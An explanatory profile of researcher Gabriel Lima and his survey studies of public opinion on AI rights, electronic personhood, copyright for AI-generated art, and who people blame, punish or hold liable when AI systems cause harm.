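# Gabriel Lima: from KAIST to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy

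## Lima's career and the idea of descriptive AI ethics

Gabriel Lima is a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum, Germany. He works in human-computer interaction, the part of computer science that studies how people use and understand computers. He studies public opinion on whether AI systems should have rights, who deserves blame and who should pay when they cause harm, and how governments should regulate them. Most of his respondents are laypeople rather than experts in law or computing.

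The name for this kind of research comes from *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021), a short paper that Lima and the data scientist Meeyoung Cha presented at a workshop in 2020 and posted online the following January. Descriptive AI ethics involves collecting evidence about what people believe. Lima and Cha wanted this evidence to inform normative AI ethics, which concerns how people ought to build, use and regulate AI.

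### Education and posts

Lima studied at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, in Daejeon. According to his curriculum vitae (Lima, 2025), he studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science from February 2017 to February 2021 and a master's, with Cha as his advisor, from March 2021 to February 2023. Cha also ran a research group at the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, and Lima listed that group as a second affiliation on the 2020 workshop paper.

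Before Lima turned to ethics, KAIST funded his 2018 undergraduate project on classifying emotion from recorded speech. By the spring of 2020 he had won a prize from the university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences for a paper on how rights for AI and robots might conflict with human rights. His master's thesis, *The Conflict Between Explainability and Responsibility in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, won the KAIST School of Computing's Outstanding Thesis Award in 2023. A paper with nearly the same title had won a best student paper award at a 2022 workshop on explainable AI, which covers methods for giving people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs.

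Lima moved to Germany in 2023. He interned with Elissa Redmiles at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems from June to August, and in September he began a doctorate in Bochum under Yixin Zou. His website, last updated in 2026, describes him as a doctoral researcher and PhD candidate, and Zou's curriculum vitae from the same year lists him as a current student.

Cha now works at the same institute. The Max Planck Society's *Korean scientist Meeyoung Cha becomes new Director at MPI-SP Bochum* dates her arrival to December 2023, three months after Lima started there with a different advisor, so their shared employer is not evidence that he followed her.

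### Collaborators and other work

After Cha, Lima's most frequent co-author is Nina Grgić-Hlača, who studies how people judge the fairness of algorithms. In the 2020 workshop paper, Lima and Cha drew on a 2018 study of criminal risk prediction by Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and two others. Their first paper with her, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), concerned algorithms that advise on bail. By May 2025, Lima and Grgić-Hlača had written eight papers together, on blame, legal damages, explanations, fairness, discrimination and copyright.

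Redmiles works on computer security, privacy and fairness. She and Lima have written at least two papers together. A 2022 paper on differences in how people perceive algorithmic fairness won the New Horizons Award at a conference on equity and algorithms. A 2025 paper is about copyright in AI-generated art.

Zou came to Bochum in 2023 with a doctorate in information from the University of Michigan. She studies security, privacy and the harms of digital technology, with particular attention to marginalised groups. She and Lima have at least four joint papers from 2025 and 2026, including one on whether citizens agree with the European Union's AI Act and one on algorithmic discrimination that earned an honourable mention at CHI 2025, a leading conference in their field. In the winter of 2025–26 they taught a course called "AI Ethics and Society" together at Ruhr University Bochum.

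Some of Lima's work lies outside AI ethics. During the pandemic he joined two surveys of COVID-19 rumours. *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found that people in poorer countries had seen more of the false claims. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* (Singh, Lima and colleagues, 2022) found that, among more than 18,000 respondents, those who thought the claims believable were also more hesitant about vaccination. With Xinru Tang, Zou and others he wrote *Beyond "Vulnerable Populations"* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop treating vulnerability as a fixed trait of certain groups and look at the situations, relations and structures that produce it.

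Lima's website also lists *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), but only as "Cambridge 2025". It is a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence*, a volume on the use of experiments to study legal ideas. Lima and Cha wrote the chapter, according to the table of contents that Bauer (2025) reproduces in *Hot Off The Press*. They report two studies of laypeople, one on the proposal to make AI systems legal persons and the other on how developers and users should share the damages when a machine causes harm.

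### The responsibility gap

Both that chapter and the 2020 proposal concern the responsibility gap, the worry that when an autonomous, self-learning system causes harm, there may be no person whom others can fairly hold responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004. Autonomy weakens human control over the system, and learning makes its behaviour hard to predict, so a harmful act may not trace back to anything a designer or user decided. A similar difficulty arises in law, where the causal link between designer and damage becomes less direct, yet suing a machine makes little sense when it can neither compensate its victims nor learn from its mistakes.

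In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, a companion paper from another workshop, Lima and Cha (2020) divided responsibility into three notions and asked who could meet the conditions for each. The first is blameworthiness, for which they took five conditions from the philosophical literature. Their answers are roughly as follows.

| Condition for blame | Developers and other people | The AI system |
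| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral agency | Yes; a company counts as a group of moral agents | No |
| Having caused the harm | Doubtful if the system learns and acts on its own | Yes |
| Knowledge | Doubtful, since the outcome was hard to foresee | No |
| Freedom | Yes, unless underage or mentally impaired | No |
| Wrongdoing | Yes | No |

No party clearly meets all five conditions, which illustrates the gap. Accountability, the second notion, is less demanding. It requires the capacity to act responsibly and a causal connection to the act. People have this capacity, though an unpredictable system weakens it. The machine has the causal connection but does not understand what acting responsibly means.

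Liability, the duty to compensate, differs from both because the law can impose it regardless of moral agency. Lima and Cha give the example of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The safety operator in the car received most of the blame, but Uber, which owned and co-manufactured the car, paid compensation. Making the AI itself liable would require electronic personhood, a legal status for advanced robots that the European Parliament had considered. The AI would also need assets or insurance from which to pay.

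Lima and Cha said that a legal system or the public might hold AI responsible alongside the people involved, though they did not claim that AI is a moral agent. They also said that this would not be a complete solution. Part of their reasoning was that people who see harm look for someone to blame, and may blame the machine because it caused the harm, whether or not it meets philosophers' other conditions for responsibility.

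Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a gap. *The ethics of autonomous technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create one, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem if they did. Lima and Cha's proposal does not depend on who is right. They hoped that evidence about the public would help those who think the gap can be closed find common ground with those who do not.

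### The 2020 proposal

*Descriptive AI Ethics* starts from a complaint about the literature. Scholars had discussed how AI could and should fit into human practices of holding others responsible, but had mostly left out the people who take part in those practices and might suffer the harm. Lima and Cha proposed a loop between the two kinds of research:

1. Philosophical work on the responsibility gap supplies questions and hypotheses.
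2. Empirical researchers test them on the public, with both quantitative and qualitative methods.
3. The results go back to normative researchers, who use them to deepen their analysis and to put it in terms that policymakers and non-experts can follow.
4. What comes out of this exchange guides the development and regulation of AI, and the cycle continues.

Development and regulation also affect each other in the model, since companies that build AI influence the rules through lobbying and self-regulation.

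Lima and Cha gave four reasons for asking the public about AI ethics. First, they treated responsibility as a relation in which somebody holds somebody else responsible, so whether the practice can extend to machines depends partly on whether ordinary people see machines as agents. Second, they thought that democracy requires giving the people most affected by AI systems a say in their design and regulation. Third, as a practical matter, public attitudes can conflict in ways that lawmakers will eventually have to deal with. An earlier study by Lima, Cha and two colleagues had found that people want to punish AI systems for causing harm while recognising that the punishment would be impossible or ineffective. Lima and Cha wanted policymakers to face such contradictions before they cause trouble. Fourth, research on fairness had found that people's preferences among mathematical definitions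 of fairness vary with the setting, which nobody could have learned from the definitions alone.

Lima and Cha were not the first to suggest consulting the public, and they objected to two existing methods. One collects judgments on moral dilemmas, such as variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill some people unless somebody diverts it towards others. These dilemmas do not resemble most situations in which AI will affect people, so conclusions about them may not transfer. The other method builds a mathematical model of people's moral judgments and turns it into policy statements. Lima and Cha called this work "extremely valuable", but a system often has many possible actions and the public many different judgments. Treating the model's output as objective truth may lose the social and cultural context and reinforce existing discrimination, so they also wanted qualitative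 research. The objection to dilemmas is the more convincing of the two, because the objection to models applies to some degree to any survey that reports an average.

Lima and Cha favoured academic and public organisations to lead the research. Companies design most of these systems and have a conflict of interest. They have reasons to ignore public input and to push for regulation that favours them. They can also use an AI system as a shield against liability or shift deserved blame onto it, and they may adopt superficial measures to look more ethical than they are. Lima and Cha wrote that this conflict "might indicate" that others should take the lead. Their caution seems right, because they give good grounds for not leaving the job to companies but say little about how universities or public bodies would ensure that they represent the public any better.

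The literature may have changed less than they hoped. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), by other researchers, still describes most work on the responsibility gap as normative and the public's views as neglected. This is only modest evidence, since researchers presenting a new survey have an incentive to describe their field as understudied.

### From what people believe to what is right

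The obvious objection to descriptive AI ethics is an old one in philosophy, that facts about how things are do not settle how they ought to be. If most people want to punish robots, it does not follow that anyone should. Majorities have held cruel and confused views before, and surveying such views carefully does not justify them.

Lima and Cha do not address this objection directly, but their model allows a reply. In their model, survey results inform normative research but do not settle it, and philosophers can still argue that the public is wrong. Lima and Cha say that the public's opinion should be weighed against those of everyone else with a stake. They also treat the wish to punish machines as a contradiction for policymakers to resolve, which would be odd if public opinion settled the matter.

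Responsibility is also a favourable case for descriptive studies. If holding someone responsible is partly a matter of people's attitudes, then studying those attitudes is part of studying responsibility, whereas studying public opinion about a bridge's safety is not part of engineering. A law that clashes badly with what people expect may also fail in practice, so a philosopher who wants the law to work has reason to know about the clash.

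This answers the crude version of the objection, in which the survey alone decides. It doesn't settle how much a finding should count when the public rejects a good argument. Lima and Cha give no rule for such cases, and their wording supports two readings. In some places they treat public opinion as evidence that helps normative researchers think. In others they want AI systems and policy to "reflect public expectations", which comes close to assuming that those expectations should prevail. The second reading needs a separate argument, probably a democratic one about who has the right to decide, which the paper only hints at.

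### The programme in 2026

Describing his research on his website in 2026, Lima wrote that he wants to embed the public's perceptions and opinions in debates about the ethical, social and legal implications of AI, so that its development and governance reflect the values of the people who use it and are affected by it. This is recognisably the central aim of descriptive AI ethics, although he does not use the phrase in that description. The group whose opinions he emphasises has varied. The 2020 paper refers mostly to the general public, whereas in May 2025 Lima said his primary objective was to align AI development and regulation with the opinions of marginalised groups.

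Lima now divides his work into three directions. The first, on people's expectations and opinions of high-risk AI systems, is essentially the 2020 programme, and he includes the AI Act study in it. The third analyses the dominant perspectives on AI's ethical and legal questions and the proposed solutions, so its subject is the people who conduct the debate rather than the public.

The second, a set of experiments on how common narratives about AI shape public opinion, goes further beyond the original proposal. In 2020 Lima and Cha wrote of public opinion largely as something for researchers to collect and pass on to philosophers and regulators. If the way people hear AI described changes their opinions of it, researchers also have to ask where an opinion came from before deciding how much weight to give it. Many of these descriptions come from companies, whose conflict of interest worried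 Lima and Cha in 2020.

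## Whether AI systems should have rights, and who owns the art they make

Legal systems already treat some non-human things as persons. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and New Zealand recognises the Whanganui River as a legal person. Electronic personhood would give advanced robots a similar status. Lima began surveying the public about it while lawyers and roboticists were still arguing over a proposal from the European Parliament.

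### Electronic personhood

In a May 2016 draft report, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to compensate for any damage they caused. A compensation fund could receive payments for a robot's services and make investments in the robot's interest.

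The resolution that the European Parliament (2017) adopted the following February was more cautious. It dropped the words about rights, leaving mostly a proposal about who pays for damage. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider the status only as one possible solution "in the long run", and said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

In 2018 more than 150 experts opposed the status in an open letter to the Commission, written by Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). They called it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that creating it could breach human rights law, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018). Critics also feared that the status would let manufacturers escape liability, according to Gizmodo Australia.

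Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) responds to the first complaint by comparing the status to that of a company, which has specific legal rights and duties but not human rights. The comparison is a weaker response to the worry about manufacturers, since people can also use a company to limit their liability.

Legislators have since moved away from the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament voted 626 to 25 to recommend rules for claims against the operators of AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future-oriented civil liability framework* notes that a resolution on intellectual property from the same day specified that AI should not have legal personality.

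At least nine American states have gone further, with legislatures introducing or enacting laws that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law, according to Meeker's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (2025). The bill goes well beyond a rule about liability, because sentience is a question of fact that a legislature cannot settle by vote.

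### What the public thought of eleven rights

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, about 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might hold. Some were rights that scholars had proposed or that non-human entities already have, and others concerned issues specific to AI.

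Respondents rated how much they agreed with a statement about each right. They then read a short set of cards about legal personhood, which took about a minute and a half on average, and answered again. The scores below run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To hold assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| To life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
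| To enter contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| To a nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| To payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| To choose an occupation freely | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| To privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| To copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| To freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | +0.17 | +0.21 |

(The first score for contracts appears in the paper without its minus sign, but the surrounding text and the later score show that it was negative.)

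Protection from cruelty was the only right with more support than opposition, and the support was slight. Respondents may have supported it without thinking that robots could suffer. The robot ethicist Kate Darling proposed the right by adapting Kant's argument about animals. She argued that people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to one another. Support also fell when the statement explicitly included the words "should have the right". Lima and colleagues concluded that people object to the cruelty but do not think a right is a reasonable way to prevent it.

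The right to hold assets received the least support. This poses a difficulty for the Parliament's proposal and for the many people who want to punish AI, because a robot would need assets to pay damages or a fine.

Younger people were more favourable than those over 34, and liberals and moderates were more favourable than conservatives. Responses did not differ overall between statements about robots and statements about AI programs.

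### How easily opinion moved

Each respondent saw one of four sets of cards, assigned at random:

- Examples of non-human entities that already hold rights, such as companies and the Whanganui River. This set raised the average score by 0.41 points, more than any other.
- An explanation that legal personhood is not exclusive to humans. This had the second-largest effect.
- Scholars' competing requirements for personhood, with a statement that they do not agree. The average rose by 0.14.
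- Examples of people with limited rights, such as slaves and women in the past and children today. The average rose by 0.13.

All 11 average scores went up, but none of the ten negative ones became positive. About 17% of the respondents who had opposed the rights overall supported them after reading the cards.

Some of this movement may come from the study's design. Respondents who see the same questions before and after reading information can guess that the researchers are interested in a change. Lima and colleagues thought this bias would be minimal, partly because the changes were consistently positive. That is a weak reason because the cards, as they acknowledged, leaned towards rights, so respondents who wanted to please the researchers would have moved in the same direction. A group that answered twice without reading any cards would have helped, but the study didn't include one.

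Answering twice does not easily explain the gap of 0.28 points between the cards about non-human entities and those about humans, since both groups did so. The examples probably had some effect. They included companies' rights to sue and to sign contracts, the two rights that gained most. Some respondents may simply have learned that lawyers use the word "person" more broadly than they had assumed.

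The wording of the questions affected answers about as much as information did. Respondents were more willing to accept that "valid contracts can have robots as parties" than that robots should be able, or have a right, to enter contracts. The gap was at least 0.46 standard deviations, while the most effective cards moved opinion on the same right by 0.44.

The wordings differed somewhat in meaning, however. "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs" would bind everyone, and it received less support than the other statements of a right to life. People who respond differently to such statements may be reacting sensibly to different proposals.

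Lima and colleagues repeated the survey with 164 US residents, whom the research firm Qualtrics recruited to match the population by age, gender and region. The two groups ranked the rights in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after them (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers did not compare the exact scores, because the cards looked different on the second platform.

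Policymakers can therefore trust the order of the rights more than the level of support for any one of them. Many respondents had probably never considered whether a robot should own property, and a minute and a half of one-sided reading shifted their answers noticeably. The survey cannot show whether the shift lasted beyond the session, or how arguments against robot rights would have affected answers. Lima and colleagues took no side on whether AI should have rights and called for testing the opposing arguments.

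### Two accounts of moral standing

Something can have legal rights without having moral standing. Companies, for example, have rights because this is useful to people. A being has moral standing if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about how to approach the question of whether an AI system could have moral standing.

On property-based accounts, a being's standing depends on whether it has certain properties, usually consciousness or sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences). People who hold this view should find out whether a machine has such a property before deciding what people owe it.

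David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh offer relational accounts, which instead base moral standing on how people and machines relate to each other. Gunkel argues that we meet others and have to respond to them before we know how they work inside, so moral consideration arises from the encounter. Coeckelbergh has argued for a more indirect kind of standing, in which a robot matters because people, who are valuable in themselves, value it or have become attached to it.

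In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) tested each relational account in an experiment on AI-generated art. They first showed 45 people images from StyleGAN2, a system trained on paintings, and asked whether a human or an AI had made each one. They kept the ten images that divided opinion most.

The experiment based on Gunkel had 140 participants. Half put a price on the ten images, from $0 to $10,000, and then rated the system's mind. The other half did the same tasks in the opposite order. If seeing the art raised the system's standing, the people who saw it first should have rated its mind higher.

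People who had seen the images did not attribute significantly more agency or experience to the system than people who had not. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for agency, such as planning and self-control, was 1.74 among those who had seen the images and 1.97 among those who had not. For experience, such as feeling pain or happiness, the averages were 0.42 and 0.25. Those who had seen the images thought the system was somewhat better at creating and experiencing art, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how highly each person priced the images.

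The experiment based on Coeckelbergh had 263 participants in four groups. One group rated the system before seeing any art. The other three first estimated a price for each image and then saw the price other people had supposedly given it. Depending on the group, this was the real median from the earlier experiment, a third of it or three times as much. The researchers also asked directly about moral standing, with items such as whether the system "deserves moral consideration" or "is more than just a tool". The average was 1.17 out of 4, with no significant difference between groups. The only effect on the system's perceived mind was negative. People who saw inflated prices attributed less agency to it than people who had not yet seen the art.

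### What the null result can show

These results count against the modest prediction that a few minutes with a machine's pictures will noticeably raise its standing in people's eyes. However, the researchers chose the sample size of the Gunkel experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one. It also measured standing through perceived agency and experience, which Gunkel says standing does not depend on. The Coeckelbergh experiment improved on this by asking direct questions, but the low prices changed people's valuations no more than the real ones did, so that part did little to vary how much people valued the art.

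The pictures are a bigger problem. Looking at ten images from an unfamiliar system creates a much weaker relationship than living alongside a robot for a year. Lima and colleagues conceded that the images may not have simulated the social interactions that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh had in mind.

And neither philosopher's main claim is a prediction about questionnaires. They argue about what should ground moral standing, and people might fail to grant it where they ought to. A large positive result would not have proved them right either, since people can become attached to things that have no moral claim on them. (Gunkel himself edited Lima and colleagues' paper for the journal, so he evidently thought the exercise worthwhile.)

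The paper also claims that properties and relations may be intertwined. Participants in the Gunkel experiment who rated the system's mind first then priced its images at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 for those who priced them first. Perhaps thinking about the machine's lack of a mind made its work seem less valuable. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the effect did not reappear in the Coeckelbergh experiment, where other people's prices may have masked it.

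There is still little research on the question. Malecki et al. (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, observe that most studies examine the reverse effect, that of attitudes to AI on people's enjoyment of its art. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which defends a relational approach, cites empirical work as a sign that the public already judges AI's moral status by relational and behavioural cues. Lima's experiments do not support that reading, but they are too narrow to refute it.

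### Later surveys of AI minds and morals

Lima ran both studies before ChatGPT existed. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, later asked 975 US residents to rate 14 AI systems, including ChatGPT, and 12 other entities. Respondents considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated every AI system above a rock and below an ant on how far an entity can be treated rightly or wrongly. A robot dog called Jennie scored highest among the AI systems on this measure.

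They were more willing to hold machines responsible. A self-driving Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. The 2021 participants had similarly rated an image generator as having moderate agency and almost no experience. The scales differ too much to measure a trend, but most people still don't seem to believe that machines feel anything, even though AI has become more capable.

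Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), in which 10% of respondents believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed at least some existing AI was.

The AI company Anthropic leaves the matter open. According to The Regulatory Review, it describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

### Who owns AI-generated art

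The 2020 survey asked whether AI should hold copyright but did not mention other possible holders. There are several, and the law is unsettled. A US judge has ruled that AI-generated images cannot be copyrighted because they lack a human author, while the Beijing Internet Court has granted them copyright. In Britain, the rights to computer-generated works go to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them, possibly the developer.

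Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, a paper they presented at CHI 2025, studied the question by holding an art competition. The creators of the ten highest-rated images would each win $25 and a place in an online gallery. The 432 participants, all US residents, fell into three groups:

- 95 creators made an image with the AI model DALL-E 3 and judged their own work.
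- 169 competing judges made and judged an image of their own, then judged four of the creators' images.
- 168 outside judges made nothing and judged four of the creators' images.

Both groups of judges could see the creators' written instructions, their discarded images and how long they had taken. On average, participants slightly agreed that making the images took creativity and effort, and were neutral about whether it took skill.

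They also said who counted as an author and who should have the right to display and copy each image. They could choose as many rights-holders as they liked.

| Candidate | Authorship score (−3 to +3) | Chosen for commercial rights | Chosen for non-commercial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists in the training data | +0.58 | about 50% | about 50% |
| User | +0.51 | over 60% | over 60% |
| AI model | +0.03 | about 19% | about 27% |
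| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | about 33% | about 41% |
| Anyone | not asked | about 9% | 58% to display, 47% to copy |

Respondents evidently distinguished authorship from ownership. They thought the company had the weakest claim to authorship, but more of them would give rights to the company than to the AI model.

The strong support for artists may be partly due to the instructions, which explained that such models learn from human-created works. In an article for Scientific American, a researcher who studies the psychology of art reports that people become less comfortable with AI art as they learn more about how it is made. Lima and colleagues acknowledged the possible influence but replied that any explanation of these models is incomplete without the training data. That is a fair defence of the wording, but the result still describes people who had just been reminded of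 the artists, and people without that reminder might give artists less credit.

Based on these opinions, Lima and his co-authors called for a more distributed form of ownership, suggested licences or royalties to pay the artists, and thought American decisions against copyright deserved reconsideration. The survey gives some support to sharing, but respondents did not choose between schemes or give up anything to pay for one. Lima and his colleagues noted that participants might have been less generous if asked to share their own prize.

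On a scale from 0 to 10, creators scored their own images 1.7 points higher than competing judges did and 2.0 points higher than outside judges did. Competing judges rated their own work about 1.6 points above other people's, but they did not mark down their rivals, although this could have helped them win.

The pattern was reversed for authorship. Competing judges gave other users 0.65 points more credit as authors than they gave themselves, and the creators claimed less authorship than competing judges gave them. Lima and colleagues suggested that people may want the benefits of a work without the liability of being its author. They also suggested that judges who saw what different people did with the same model came to appreciate the human contribution more.

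People did not favour themselves when they assigned rights, either. Lima and colleagues inferred that self-interest appears when real money is at stake and fades when the rights are hypothetical. This is plausible, but the two questions also differed in subject, since participants judged how good a picture was in one and who should control it in the other. A cleaner test would be to ask two groups the same question and pay only one of them according to the answer.

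## Whom people blame, punish and expect to pay when AI causes harm

Between 2020 and 2023, Lima and his colleagues ran several surveys asking laypeople whom they blame, whom they want to punish and who they think should pay when an AI system causes harm. The philosophical debate about the responsibility gap is instead about who deserves blame.

### Eight senses of responsibility in bail decisions

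Some American judges see a risk score from a computer program such as COMPAS before they decide whether to release a defendant on bail. For *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha drew 100 real cases from the records of 7,214 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. They treated low scores as advice to grant bail and high scores as advice to deny it.

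They ran two surveys of US residents, with 200 people in the first and 194 in the second after attention checks. In the first, a judge took advice from either an AI program or another human judge, and always followed it. In the second, set in an imaginary court, an AI program and human judges took turns making the decision. Each participant read eight cases, four involving an AI, and learned whether the defendant had committed another crime within two years. They then rated their agreement with statements about the advisor or decision-maker on a scale from −3 to +3.

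The statements covered eight senses of "responsible" from philosophy and psychology (blame and praise count as one). The last two columns show how much higher people rated humans than AI programs, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Sense | Meaning | Advisors | Decision-makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | It is the agent's job to protect the defendant's rights or prevent further crime | +0.33* | +0.28* |
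| Authority | The agent is in charge of doing so | +0.75* | +0.89* |
| Power | The agent has the necessary skills | +0.65* | +0.80* |
| Obligation | The agent should make sure that it happens | +0.28* | +0.21* |
| Answerability | The agent should justify its advice or decision | +0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | The agent's decision led to the outcome | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Blame | The agent deserves blame for a bad outcome | +0.11 | +0.03 |
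| Praise | The agent deserves praise for a good outcome | +0.13 | +0.46* |
| Liability | The agent should compensate those harmed | +0.12 | −0.05 |

People thought that carrying out and overseeing the task was more a human's responsibility than a machine's, with the largest gaps in authority and skill. But when a decision went wrong, they blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role. They also saw it as the cause, and thought it should pay compensation, to a similar degree.

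Agreement was low for both blame and liability, lower than for any other sense, and people blamed an AI program about as little as they blamed a judge. Lima and his co-authors suggest that respondents may not have expected anyone to pay compensation, since at least 21 states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned. Respondents may also have thought the court or the government should pay.

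The paper explains the equal blame with the Path Model of Blame, a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused a bad event, and then whether the act was intentional. If it was not, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to do so. Respondents thought humans and AI caused the harm to a similar degree, which fits the first step. But they also thought the AI had less of a duty and less skill, which should have reduced its blame at the later steps unless they regarded its errors as intentional. Equal causation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the equal blame.

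Praise followed a different pattern, with human judges receiving more credit for good decisions than AI decision-makers did. Lima and his co-authors attributed the difference to a general impulse to blame someone when harm occurs. They concluded, much as Lima and Cha had in 2020, that society could hold AI systems responsible, but only alongside the people involved.

The participants were younger and much more liberal than the US population. The judge in the first survey always followed the advice, so that survey cannot show whom people blame when a judge overrules an AI.

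### The wish to punish machines

Punishing a machine is harder to make sense of than blaming one. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap" that arises because people who suffer harm want to punish a culpable wrongdoer, and a machine cannot be one. In a short 2020 paper, *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?*, Lima and three colleagues found that people assign punishment to AI systems, though less than to humans. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues studied that conflict with 3,315 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

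Each respondent read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a person, and was either completely autonomous or under human supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48 on average and the punishment they deserved at 1.42, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for people. Respondents thought the machines were barely aware of their actions (0.54, versus 1.92 for people). Whether the machine was a robot or a program made little difference.

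Before reading the case, those assigned to a machine had answered five questions about whether punishing it could work. These scores run from −2 to +2:

- Punishment would satisfy the wish for retribution: −0.89.
- It would deter the machine from future offences: −0.75.
- The machine would learn from its wrongful actions: +0.55.
- Machines should be able to hold assets: −0.96.
- Machines should have some physical independence: −0.55.

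The last two concern feasibility. Paying damages requires assets, and Lima and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine criminally punishing something with no physical independence.

On average, respondents wanted to punish machines even though they had just said that punishment would neither deter nor satisfy retribution, and had refused to grant what punishment would require. The order of the questions makes this more convincing, because people who wanted to appear consistent would have punished less. A second survey of 244 people, who matched the US population demographically, gave similar results. The contradiction did not apply equally to everyone. A significant number wanted no punishment at all, and people who expected punishment to deter or to satisfy retribution wanted more of it (the correlations were 0.34 and 0.28).

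Respondents thought that machines could learn from their mistakes, so by "punish" they may have meant something closer to "correct". Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be the crucial component of the desire to punish, but in their data, people who believed in reform were no keener on punishment than people who did not (the correlation was −0.02).

In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) nevertheless take these findings to mean that people see the punishment of AI as mainly reformative. They contrast the findings with an older experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. This looks more like retribution, and it suggests that calm survey answers may understate how people act when a machine has treated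 them unfairly.

Ungless and her co-authors worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to AI harm leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. Punishing the developer may not satisfy a victim who blames the machine, and people may not regard deleting a program as a punishment. Ungless and colleagues call Lima's studies vital first work and ask for experiments that vary the severity of the harm and test people's willingness to punish indirectly. The 2021 survey could not settle what would satisfy victims, because it measured how much punishment people thought a machine deserved but did not compare kinds of punishment.

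Respondents did not want to punish machines alone. The survey also asked about other parties whom existing law could hold liable, such as the manufacturer (under product liability) and the system's supervisor. Respondents considered all of them responsible and deserving of punishment to a similar degree. They assigned more responsibility and punishment to supervisors who were actually supervising the machine, and more to the other parties when the machine was autonomous.

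Lima and his co-authors took this as support for sharing liability. They suggested starting from joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full compensation from any one liable party. They did not argue for punishing AI, and they concluded that electronic personhood based on legal duties did not seem viable.

### What changes blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested what makes people blame an AI system, its developer or its user. The user here is the organisation that deploys the system. They ran three experiments, with 1,153 participants in total, about an AI system's decision on a person called Taylor:

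- In the first (209 people), the system rejected Taylor's application for a job as a software developer.
- In the second (406 people), a hospital's system gave low priority to Taylor, a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. After an eight-hour wait, she either received medication or died.
- The third (538 people) used similar hospital cases. Taylor was either a woman or African American and had symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure.

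The system gave either no explanation, an ordinary one (such as Taylor's lack of experience), or a discriminatory one (such as Taylor being a woman). Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame each party deserved.

An ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed any of the three parties. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer and less for the user. The patient's death mainly increased blame of the user. The table lists the experiments in order and shows how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for.

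| Factor | AI system | Developer | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of explanation (all three experiments) | 1%, 2%, 0% | 17%, 6%, 7% | 8%, 2%, 1% |
| Death of the patient (second and third) | 2%, 4% | 2%, 3% | 7%, 8% |

Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. Developers decide how a system works and what it explains, while users decide whether to adopt it and so have more influence over the harm. How much people blamed the machine hardly changed, even when it rejected someone for being a woman.

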